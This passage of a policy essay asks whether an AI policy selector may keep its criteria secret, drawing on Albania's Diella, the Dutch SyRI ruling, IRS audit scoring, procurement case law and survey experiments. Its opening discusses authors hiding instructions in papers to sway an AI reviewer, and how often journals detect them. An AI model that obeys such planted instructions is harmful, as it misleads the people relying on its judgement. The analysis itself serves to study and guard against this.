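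If authors can hide instructions in their papers and journals catch a moderate share of them, only authors with weak papers take the risk, so catching one reveals that the paper is weak. For example, if 50 of 100 papers are weak, all 50 contain hidden instructions and the journal detects 40% of them, it can discard 20 weak papers. The share of good papers among the rest rises from 50% to 62.5%. If detection were perfect, authors with weak papers would presumably not try, and the journal would lose this information. In Gans's model, the information and the risk of manipulation also lead referees to go back to reading some papers themselves.

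This benefit disappears if the AI is at least a moderately good judge. Strong detection is then best, because journals can rely on the AI alone. A policy selector should probably have strong detection however well it judges. Part of the benefit in the model comes from referees going back to their own reading, and a selector that nobody may overrule has no such referees. An undetected message could also decide a national policy, and that harm would outweigh the benefit of learning that some other proposals were weak.

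In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans considers how human reviewers may change what they investigate if they know which issues an AI report will check, even if they see the report only after submitting their reviews. Similarly, if operators announced that their AI checks the arithmetic in a costing, human critics could spend their time on the assumptions behind it. However, proposers would also learn what the AI does not check.

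### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government is the only one in these cases that promised to let an AI make the final choice. Its state information technology agency, AKSHI, launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025 to help people use public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister and said it would help make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% free of corruption", as AP reported. According to anticor.world (2025), the plan was for Diella to choose the winner of every tender.

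By November 2026, the government had a more modest plan, under which people would still make the decisions. In a speech published by its Media and Information Agency, Rama described a new electronic system that would draw on more than 40 public registers to build a digital file on each business, so companies would no longer have to collect documents before bidding. AI would also analyse risks and help draft tender documents. But he said the government was only now ready to start building it. The same month, the public broadcaster reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella (Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

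Diella may never have chosen a winner. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. According to Charter97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. They wrote this only three months after its appointment, and they still called Albania's compliance with EU procurement standards "problematic". Rama's own figures suggest that procurement was becoming more competitive before Diella's appointment. Contracts negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, and Diella was a minister for only the last few months of that period.

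The government has described what Diella will do in much more detail than how Diella will do it. Rama promised "absolute transparency" for businesses, and the government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But as of August 2026, the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Procurement law usually requires buyers to state in advance how they will compare bids. A bidder would also want to know what makes Diella flag a company as a risk, since a flag could count against the company before anyone compares the bids.

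AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, is under investigation. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and courts or prosecutors have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. In August 2026, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group (Tirana Times, 2026). These are allegations, and nobody had been indicted when IntelliNews described the case that month. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

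Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* reports that the case has nevertheless led people to ask whether officials could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption or feed it false data. Secret criteria would make either kind of interference harder to notice. If an official gave a favoured company's bids a small hidden advantage, the losing bidders would see only that they had lost. Publishing the criteria would let them object to a biased rule, but the software could still apply a different one. Someone independent of the agency would have to rerun past tenders on Diella's software to rule that out.

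## How courts and statutes have settled the conflict

Courts and legislatures have had to decide whether a government may hide a scoring rule that people would exploit if they knew it. None of them had an AI policy selector in mind, but they too weighed the public's claim to reasons against the government's fear that people would game the rule.

### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing tax or benefit fraud. It compared files from municipalities, the tax office, benefit agencies and other bodies, covering 17 categories of data. Each warning sign added points to a person's score, and rarer signs added more. Analysts checked the people whose scores passed a cut-off, and the ministry could then send investigators a "risk report" about them. The law did not require anyone to tell these people about the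 report.

Several civil society groups sued the state, which described SyRI as a simple decision tree but would not disclose the warning signs or the model, because citizens could then adjust their conduct. One of the few published examples of a warning sign was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles within a short time. A fraudster who knew about this sign could register the vehicles in a relative's name.

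The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link files to fight it. But it ruled that the law behind SyRI had no binding effect, because the system was too hard to understand and verify to justify its intrusion into private life. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people without one could not tell whether the government had handled their data properly. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and without seeing the model, nobody could rule out that it was picking out poor people or immigrants.

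Secrecy also weakened the state's defence, because the judges could not check whether SyRI really was a simple decision tree or whether the inspectorate that ran the analysis had validated the warning signs. The operators of an AI that selects policies would have the same difficulty if they kept a selection test secret and then had to prove it was fair.

The judgment is narrower than Human Rights Watch (2020) suggests when it reports that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. The judges did not estimate how much fraud would result from disclosure, and they refused to order the state to hand over the model. They objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", which implies that some safeguards might have been enough. An independent review of each project might have been one, since the court criticised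 its absence. The group that advised the minister on projects consisted of bodies with their own interest in fighting fraud. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, so no higher court ruled on which safeguards would suffice.

Under European human rights law, a law that intrudes on private life must be clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. The Dutch state kept SyRI's model secret so that people could not adjust their conduct to it. The court left open whether SyRI's legal basis was clear enough. The requirement and the secrecy are compatible if the rules about who may claim a benefit are public and only the method of catching cheats is secret, much like Dan-Cohen's separate rules for the public and for officials. This separation is harder for an AI that selects policies, because honest proposers are trying to meet the same criteria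 that dishonest ones exploit.

### The American tax score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) discloses that it scores tax returns by computer, but it keeps the formula secret. The score estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, based on past audits of similar returns. Staff review the highest-scoring returns and choose some to audit. If taxpayers knew how many points each deduction added, they could claim false deductions while keeping their scores too low to attract attention.

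In the 1970s, Philip and Susan Long asked the IRS for data from the intensive audits it used to build its formula for selecting returns to audit. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that the IRS might have to release such data after removing anything that identified individual taxpayers. Congress responded in 1981 by exempting the IRS from disclosing its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. Congress had good reason to include the data, because a statistician could have used it to fit a similar formula.

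Differences in the legal setting help explain why the American score survived and the Dutch one did not. The Dutch judges could set a statute aside for violating the right to private life, while Congress had expressly authorised the IRS's secrecy. SyRI also combined files from many agencies, whereas the IRS score rates the return a taxpayer has filed. The stakes do not explain the different outcomes, because both scores only start an investigation and both countries publish the rules on what people owe or may claim.

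Congress authorised this secrecy in a public statute, which comes close to Thompson's second-order publicity. However, it left the judgement about serious harm to the head of the department that wants to keep the secret.

An audited taxpayer can dispute the result in court, where the tax code determines the bill and the audit score doesn't matter. Residents would have no similar review, because the AI's score is the decision. Like Lazear's model of speed checks, the American rule therefore supports keeping spot checks secret much better than it supports keeping weights secret.

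### The exemption for helping people evade the law

The US Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal records, with nine exemptions. Exemption 7(E) covers law enforcement techniques and guidelines whose disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". In 2009, a federal appeals court applied it to guidelines the law firm Mayer Brown had requested on how the IRS settled disputes over a type of tax shelter. The court let the IRS withhold them because people who knew the likely settlement could work out in advance whether the shelter was worth the risk. The IRS did not have to prove that anybody would do so.

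This is a low bar, but it applies only to law enforcement. For about thirty years, some courts had also let agencies withhold other records that might help lawbreakers, by stretching an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ended this in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington state, had asked for maps showing how far an explosion there might reach. The Navy refused because it feared the maps would help an attacker. The court held that the personnel exemption covers only personnel matters, and that the Navy would have to find another exemption or ask Congress for one. An agency therefore cannot withhold a record just because it fears people will misuse it, unless Congress has made that fear a ground for secrecy.

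Exemption 7(E) would not protect a selector's criteria from gaming, because a company that writes a school policy to suit a pass-rate criterion breaks no law. The Privacy Act of 1974 is a closer precedent. It lets agencies withhold federal job examination material from candidates if disclosing it would compromise "the objectivity or fairness" of the examination. A selector's operators could defend hidden tests on the same ground.

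Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency has to justify withholding records, and judges can examine the disputed records in private. In the case over SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud, the judges in The Hague never saw the model.

### What bidders for public contracts must be told

Public procurement, the task Albania wants Diella to oversee, resembles policy selection more closely than fraud detection does, because a public buyer announces what it wants, companies submit proposals, and the buyer chooses among them.

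Article 67 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive requires buyers to publish their criteria and the weight of each, unless price alone decides. They may state a weight as a range, or list the criteria in order of importance if they have objective reasons for not setting weights. They may not use criteria so loose that they can pick whomever they like, and they must be able to verify the information that bidders give them. A selector that relied on authors' forecasts of pass rates would have difficulty meeting the verification requirement.

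In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled how much public buyers may withhold about how they score bids. In 2012, the Flemish government invited bids for a housing survey and announced that quality and price would count for 50 points each, but not that it would rate quality only as high, satisfactory or low. Three of the four bidders received "high", so price decided between them. Ipsos won at €913,570, and Dimarso, which had bid €987,360, sued.

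The court held that buyers must publish the criteria and weights but need not publish the method they use to score bids. The method must not alter the published weights, and buyers should normally set it before opening the bids, to avoid favouritism. The court suggested that the Flemish method might have given price decisive weight, and left that question to a Belgian court.

The Belgian court had warned that the choice of scoring method can determine the winner, as the actual bids show. One method gives the cheapest bid the maximum 50 points for price and scores the others in proportion, so that a bid costing twice as much gets 25. Another gives the cheapest bid 50 points and the most expensive zero, and places the rest on a straight line between them. The company with the low quality rating submitted the cheapest bid for the basic survey, at €842,607.70, and Dimarso submitted the most expensive.

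| Method for scoring price | Ipsos | Dimarso | Quality points by which Dimarso must lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 46.1 | 42.7 | More than 3.4 |
| On a straight line | 25.5 | 0 | More than 25.5 |

The published weights are 50 and 50 in both rows, yet Dimarso needs a small advantage in quality under one method and an enormous one under the other. Residents who knew a selector's weights but not how it converted costs into points could therefore badly misjudge its priorities.

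But publishing the method would help people game it. A bidder who knew that the buyer scored prices on a straight line could ask a friendly company to bid €2 million. That bid would get the zero score, and the gap between Ipsos and Dimarso would shrink from 25.5 points to 3.2. A lobby could manipulate an AI selector in the same way by adding one very expensive policy to the list of options.

The judges allowed buyers some leeway for a different reason, which was that evaluators need to organise their work and adapt their method to the circumstances. In earlier cases, they had also let buyers set the weights of sub-criteria after bidding closed, but only if knowing the weights could not have affected how companies prepared their bids. This condition is nearly the opposite of the one in the gaming argument, where a criterion is worth hiding only if knowing it would change what companies submit.

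*TNS Dimarso* applied an older directive, from 2004. In *Should evaluation committees Be Banned From Using 'soft quality metrics'*, Sanchez-Graells expected the court's interpretation to matter beyond that directive. But the law firm Mills & Reeve points out that buyers must now make "procurement documents" available electronically, a broad term that might include evaluation methods. Another firm, Bevan Brittan, complains that the judgment left difficult questions unresolved.

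### The American version and its rewrite

American buyers can be vaguer about weights. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires them to state all the factors and significant subfactors that will affect the award, and their relative importance. They must also state whether the non-price factors combined matter significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. They need not disclose the rating method. A buyer can meet these requirements without publishing numerical weights, although the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *2015.304 Evaluation factors* requires that agency to state any it uses.

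The US government is rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). It posted new text for negotiated contracts on September 30, 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, told its staff that from November 3 they should follow this text instead of the codified version (Koses, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, 2025). The new text moves the rules on evaluation factors from section 15.304 to 15.104 (Edwards, *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*). The government did not formally propose changing the codified version until September 18, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026).

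The duty to state the factors and their relative importance should survive, because Koses lists the statutes that impose it among those the new text retains. The permission to keep the rating method secret comes from the regulation, but buyers would hardly need that permission unless another law required them to disclose the method.

Koses also lists a statute against leaking procurement information, including plans for evaluating bids. Officials may not pass those plans to a favoured company before the award. A similar ban could help keep a selector's secrets from reaching only the best-connected proposers.

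Losing bidders can also enforce the rules by protesting to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. In a 2011 decision reproduced by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, the office found that an agency had misled companies about how it would consider price, and recommended that the agency clarify its request. In another case, a company objected that the Air Force had compared how much government work each bidder had done, although the published criteria didn't expressly mention this. The office rejected the complaint because buyers need not list everything they may consider under a factor, which leaves evaluators considerable discretion even when the factors are public.

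Public criteria are workable in procurement partly because the winner signs a contract. The Flemish survey required at least 7,000 interviews, and a company that wins by promising 7,000 has to carry them out. But Edwards distinguishes a proposal's promises from its other contents, and observes that much of what American buyers evaluate is not a promise. Even less of a school policy can be enforced, since nobody can sue its author if pass rates fail to rise by 6 points.

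### Explaining automated decisions

Procurement law concerns what bidders may know before they bid. EU data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation after an automated decision.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The company claimed that telling her more would reveal a trade secret.

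The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, because she could not exercise her right to contest the decision without it. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, but the court said that a complex formula alone would not be enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be.

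A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the court held that EU law ruled this out because a regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case. A claim that disclosure would invite gaming could go through the same procedure, but the court did not consider such a claim.

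The suggested form of explanation is almost ideal for someone who wants to game the criteria. In the earlier example with secret weights of 0.7 for pass rates and 0.3 for cost savings, proposal A beat B by 4.8 to 4.7. Without revealing the scores or the weights, the operators could tell B's author that B would have tied with A if its pass-rate rise had been 5.14 instead of 5, or its cost saving 4.33 instead of 4. But if 0.14 points on pass rates are worth as much as 0.33 on cost, pass rates must count for about 0.33/0.14 = 2.4 times as much as cost. An author who assumes that the weights add up to 1 can therefore work out from a single losing proposal that they are roughly 0.7 and 0.3.

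The EU's AI Act adds two duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 26 requires organisations that use AI to make or help make such decisions to tell the people concerned. Article 86 lets anyone significantly affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these uses to December 2027 at the latest.

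Neither law would help much when an AI selects public policies. The AI Act doesn't list choosing public policy as a high-risk use. The data protection right applies to decisions that use someone's personal data, and an AI could choose between two school policies without using any. A parent whose child receives a worse education under the chosen policy couldn't demand to know why the AI chose it, though she could demand to know why an AI refused her a phone contract.

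Separate laws govern whether public bodies must explain rules that apply to everyone. The EU's treaties require it to give reasons for its legal acts. An American agency making a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts have also expected agencies to disclose the technical data they rely on, so that people can criticise it. But American legislators don't have to explain their votes. An AI that took over an agency's work might therefore inherit strict duties to explain itself, while one that took over a legislature's might inherit hardly any, even though it would have more power.

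### Competing for approval and avoiding detection

The rules are more tolerant of secrecy when the government is trying to catch people than when it invites them to compete.

| Field | What people can know | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch fraud detection | A few warning signs, which the court found too little | Possibly the model, with better safeguards |
| American tax audits | That a score exists | The formula and the data behind it |
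| American law enforcement records | Whatever is not exempt | Techniques, and guidelines that would help people evade the law |
| EU public contracts | The criteria and usually their weights | The evaluation method |
| American public contracts | The factors and their relative importance | The rating method |
| Automated credit decisions in the EU | The principles applied, on request | The full algorithm, and trade secrets if a regulator or court agrees |

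Procurement is the better model for a selector's factors and weights. Policy proposers are like bidders, and even an honest bidder may offer the wrong thing without knowing what the buyer wants. Tax audits are a better model for checks on proposers' figures, because those checks are meant to catch people who inflate them, and an honest taxpayer can fill in a return without knowing what triggers an audit.

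In most of these fields, an outsider can also review at least part of what the organisation keeping the secret does. Procurement law lets buyers hide their method, but losing bidders can still challenge the award. EU data protection law lets a company keep a trade secret only if a regulator or court agrees. The SyRI law failed partly because it had no independent review of projects in advance. If nobody may overrule a selector, an outsider could still review its secrets, but could not reopen a choice after finding that a hidden test had distorted it.

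These decisions show what judges and legislators thought fair or lawful, but the outcomes may still have been bad. Congress protected the tax formula because it predicted harm from disclosure, not because it had compared a public formula with a secret one. The claimants in the Dutch case argued that SyRI's projects had caught little fraud, and the court held that the government did not have to establish the system's effectiveness in advance. The judges in *TNS Dimarso* were deciding whether Flanders could keep its scoring method secret, so they had no reason to ask whether Dimarso would have carried out a better survey than Ipsos.

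## Surveys on whether people accept decisions with hidden criteria

A selector could satisfy the courts and still choose policies that residents regard as unfair. People who think a decision was unfair are less inclined to comply with it, and forcing them to is expensive. Researchers have therefore run survey experiments on what makes people accept automated public decisions. Most of these experiments concern a decision about one person, such as a refused visa, so applying their results to a policy that binds everyone takes some guesswork.

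### The case for giving reasons without opening the process

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, argue that a government can win acceptance for an AI's decisions by justifying them, and that disclosing the whole process may do harm. They take the process to include the AI's code, its training data and officials' discussions about its goals.

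Supporters of full transparency expect it to make officials behave better, help people understand decisions, make people feel in control and seem fair in itself. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht doubt all four. Officials who deliberate in public are reluctant to change their minds or ask questions that sound stupid. Most people can't find what matters in so much code and data, and some will suspect that the published code is not the code in use. People who see how governments really decide may also be disappointed. If the code were simple enough for the public to follow, it would be easier to game.

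A justification is short enough to read and identifies who is responsible, so people can object when something is obviously wrong without constantly monitoring the government. Auditors and researchers could still examine the rest.

Officials may invent good-sounding reasons after the fact. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht respond to this concern by citing research on European Union lobbyists, who have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. This is mildly reassuring about people, but it doesn't help with an AI whose stated rationale may not match the computation behind its choice.

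Their argument also gives less support to hidden criteria than it first seems to. They expect the reasons a government gives to include the AI's goals and the weight it gives each one. In their example of a good explanation, a bank tells a rejected borrower how much collateral she needs and what share of borrowers with less collateral have defaulted. An equally full explanation from a policy selector would tell proposers what to aim for. Operators who hid a factor from residents would disclose less than de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht recommend.

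### How much difference a reason makes

The most detailed test of different reasons is a German study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), which showed 4,250 people letters from public authorities in three invented cases. In one, the local government refused a mother's request for a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre near home. The others concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister and a student applying for a master's programme.

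Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Henning and Langenbach also varied the reason in the letter. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised that average across the three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

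| What the letter added | In the daycare case | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty reason | The authority followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | She could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
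| The criteria and the cause of the result | The centres she chose have no places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When the decision letter gave no reason, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human ones. When the letter explained the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. Henning and Langenbach's estimates imply that people see an automated decision with an individual explanation as about 0.6 points fairer than a human decision with no reason. They still see an automated decision with only general criteria as slightly less fair than that unexplained human decision.

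This suggests that the AI's operators would gain more acceptance by explaining why a particular policy was chosen than by publishing the criteria alone. But every letter that explained the individual case also stated the criteria, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would work as well if the criteria stayed hidden.

It is also unclear which row of the table applies to a parent living under a new school policy. An explanation such as "Proposal A won because it raises pass rates by 6 points" is specific to the decision, but it isn't about her or her child. It might affect her as much as the daycare letter affected its readers, or only as much as a statement of general criteria would.

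For university admission decisions made by a person, participants thought the decision fairer if the letter cited only "applicable regulations" than if it stated the actual criteria. This uninformative reason did about as well as a full explanation of the student's case. When the decision was automated, citing regulations and stating the criteria had no detectably different effect. Some participants may have read the admission criteria and disagreed with them. If so, the lower rating supports disclosure, because residents need to know a selector's criteria to object to bad ones.

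### Explaining a result and opening the algorithm to inspection

None of the German letters offered access to the algorithm, so they can't show whether people want that as well as an explanation. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested the two separately in two scenarios. One was a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the result increased trust more than giving access to the algorithm did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects were not consistent across the scenarios.

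A later attempt to repeat the study had mixed results. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that Fang and colleagues (2025) again found that explanations increase trust, but also found that access mattered.

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) also reports evidence for openness, from Finnish experiments on automated decisions in child protection with a representative sample of 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both groups saw the decisions as more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a person kept some discretion. The effects were larger among administrators, so officials designing a selector may be more impressed by its openness than the public is.

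These results support half of de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's argument. Giving people reasons makes them more accepting, and in Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment it had a larger effect than giving access. The results offer little support for the other half, that full transparency can reduce acceptance, since neither the replication nor the Finnish study reports such a loss. But a short survey is a weak test of that claim. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht expect acceptance to fall when people work through an algorithm's code or watch officials argue about its goals, and survey respondents only read that the algorithm is open to inspection.

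### Accuracy and explanation

The main argument for keeping criteria secret is that secrecy keeps the selection accurate, so it matters how much people care about accuracy. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults to each judge five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random in nine respects, including accuracy, explanations and human involvement.

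People found an algorithm more acceptable if the people it affected would get notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and if a person was involved in the decision. Accuracy had the most influence on whether the algorithm seemed efficient, but the policy area had the most influence on whether it seemed fair and acceptable. Operators who defend a secret test as improving accuracy might therefore convince residents that the selector is efficient but not that it is acceptable.

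Still, Haim and Yogev's participants didn't face the selector's dilemma, because they never had to accept a less accurate algorithm to get an explanation. The features varied independently, so an algorithm could be both accurate and well explained.

Many people have also given the subject little thought. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) found that almost none of its participants, who were members of the British public, knew that the government used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set A-level exam results in 2020. Even after discussing examples, participants thought they would be unlikely to use published information about algorithms in their daily lives. Their answers, like those in the experiments, are partly first reactions to an unfamiliar idea. Parents might feel more strongly about a selector that had just changed their children's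 school.

### Whether the danger of gaming would persuade people

No survey experiment appears to have measured whether people accept a government hiding its criteria when they are told the reason is to prevent gaming. Existing studies only compare decisions that come with more or less information.

The answer is hard to guess from those results. People might accept the secrecy just because the government gave a reason, as they did with the empty reason in Germany. They might also think the reason is good, since most people understand why pupils can't see an exam paper in advance. But honest proposers may resent being treated as potential cheats, and residents may suspect that the operators are protecting themselves.

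An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling four groups about the same selection of a school policy:

- The first group learns the criteria.
- The second learns only that the criteria are secret.
- The third learns that they are secret because proposers would otherwise game them.
- The fourth learns that they are secret "under the applicable regulations".

If the third group were no more accepting than the fourth, this would suggest that citing the danger of gaming persuades people no better than an empty phrase. With about 420 people in each group and three cases per person, as in the German study, the researchers could expect to detect a difference of about a quarter of a point. They could add a fifth group that is also told that an independent auditor has checked the criteria.

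Surveys could also make people choose between effectiveness and openness. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2024), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, showed more than 3,000 Germans different versions of algorithms for policing and health care to see how respondents ranked effectiveness against transparency and stakeholder involvement. A similar study could offer one selector that keeps its criteria secret and picks the best policy eight times out of ten, and another that publishes them and picks it seven times out of ten. By varying the second selector's success rate, researchers could estimate how many good policies people would give up for openness.

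The researchers should also return to the same participants later and tell them that a secret criterion led the AI to choose a bad policy. If an AI selects policies every year, people have to keep accepting its secrecy after a failure like that. Ratings collected minutes after people first hear about the secrecy can't show whether they would.

### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) implies that secret criteria could be illegitimate even if such experiments found that most people would accept them. The paper distinguishes between the public's belief that someone is entitled to power and the moral conditions that entitle them to it. People can be wrong about whether those conditions hold, just as the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came to light.

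Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems. People stop questioning an institution once it is part of daily life, and computer decisions can seem more objective than they are. Many systems are also proprietary, so outsiders have little information to judge them by. This last problem is particularly serious when a selector's criteria are secret, because residents would be approving criteria they haven't seen.

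Stone and Mittelstadt cite de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht as an example of research that focuses on public beliefs. This is a fair description, but de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht say plainly that they are discussing perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that perceptions matter. Public support affects whether a system can keep operating, and the threat of losing it can push those in charge to behave better.

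In the school example, the selector chose proposal C over A, although children would have learned far more under A. The operators could tell parents that C won because it will raise pass rates by 7 points, compared with 6 for A. This reason is true, specific and easy to understand, so it is probably the kind that raises fairness ratings most. If it satisfies parents, fewer of them will object to the bad rule behind the choice.

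Trust is also fairly easy to gain. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* that any form of explanation makes people trust a recommendation more, possibly because they see the government making an effort.

Human oversight has a similar effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer did very little, but among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A selector's operators could do this by hiring an official who signs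 every choice but cannot change any of them.

Some explanations also help a proposer much more than they help the public. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* criticises explanations that tell people only what would have changed the result, because they help someone pursue a better outcome but not judge whether the decision was reasonable. B's author could use such an explanation to estimate the selector's weights, but it wouldn't tell parents why pass rates should count at all. In Germany, such explanations nevertheless raised fairness ratings almost as much as stating the cause did.

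Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the whole system, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. For a school policy selector, the government would have to defend using pass rates to measure learning and say which children gain or lose from it. Proposers would then also learn that the selector uses pass rates.

Future surveys could test whether an explanation helps people judge a rule. Researchers could ask one group to rate the choice of A over B, where the better policy won, and another to rate the choice of C over A, where the worse policy won. Only some participants in each group would see an explanation. A useful explanation would raise ratings of the first choice and lower ratings of the second. If it raised both equally, residents would trust the operators more but be no better at spotting a bad criterion.

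## Ways to disclose part of the criteria

Operators who say they are hiding a criterion to prevent gaming may be telling the truth, or they may be hiding a poor or self-serving one. Outsiders can't tell which, so Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that decision-makers should not have the final say over what they keep secret.

Cofone and Strandburg treat anyone who runs an important decision system as an agent acting for the public. Such an agent pays for a better measure but doesn't bear most of the harm that a bad one causes, so it may prefer to keep the bad one and hide it. It won't admit this and will instead cite the risk of gaming or the need to protect trade secrets. New York City, for example, doesn't tell parents exactly how its school admissions lottery works, partly because officials fear that parents would game it. That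 fear may be justified, but Cofone and Strandburg would require officials to show that it is.

### Making operators justify a secret

Cofone and Strandburg would start by disclosing a system's error profile, which records how often it wrongly approves people and how often it wrongly rejects them, both overall and for each social group. The group rates matter because a system that is right about 90% of people overall could be right about 97% of one group and only 65% of another. Publishing these rates doesn't help anyone game the system, because they don't show how it reaches its decisions.

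The burden of proof then shifts in stages:

1. The operator publishes the error profile and explains how it calculated the rates. An operator that has no error profile has already failed.
2. If errors are common, or fall mainly on one group or in one direction, the operator has to justify them.
3. If the justification is poor, the operator has to disclose more, even if it says that this would invite gaming.

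The error profile also helps outsiders judge whether the fear of gaming is justified. Gaming produces undeserved approvals, so an operator that already tolerates many of them has trouble explaining why it worries about a few more, and a system that is often wrong has little accuracy to protect. Very accurate systems are usually hard to game because they tend to measure things that take a lot of effort to fake. For example, few people would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get a job at a charity.

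The hard cases are mostly systems of middling quality. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret, gameable proxy is sometimes the best option, because a measure that is accurate, unbiased and hard to game would be too difficult or expensive to develop. They also accept secrecy for some accurate measures. If only gang members use a certain hideout, being seen there is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere.

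That exception may be the normal case for a policy selector. Pass rates could track learning closely across hundreds of ordinary school policies because none of their authors changed the exams. The first author to rewrite the exams would break the link between pass rates and learning, much as the gang does by moving. So a criterion's good record doesn't show that it is safe to publish.

A selector's error profile would also be hard to calculate, because nobody sees how the rejected policies would have turned out. Operators could instead test the selector on pairs of school programmes that trials have already compared. Suppose it picks the better programme in 30 of 40 pairs, and all ten mistakes favour programmes that came with easier exams. Publishing this result would expose the flaw that let proposal C beat the better proposal A, but it would also give proposers a strong hint that easier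 exams help a programme get selected.

Cofone and Strandburg want disclosure to vary by type of information, audience and timing. For example, the public might see error rates while only regulators see the code, and further details might come out only if the first disclosures raise doubts. A selector's operators could apply this idea in at least five ways.

### Public goals and secret tests

The simplest design resembles public procurement, where buyers publish their criteria but can keep their scoring method secret. For example, the operators could announce that they want children to learn more and that the selector gives learning a weight of 70% and cost a weight of 30%, but keep secret the test used to score learning.

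Residents can then object to the goal or to the importance given to cost. But they can't discover that the selector measures learning by exam passes, so parents can't warn the operators about proposals like C. Proposers can easily guess that exams matter, but they have little else to exploit in the first year.

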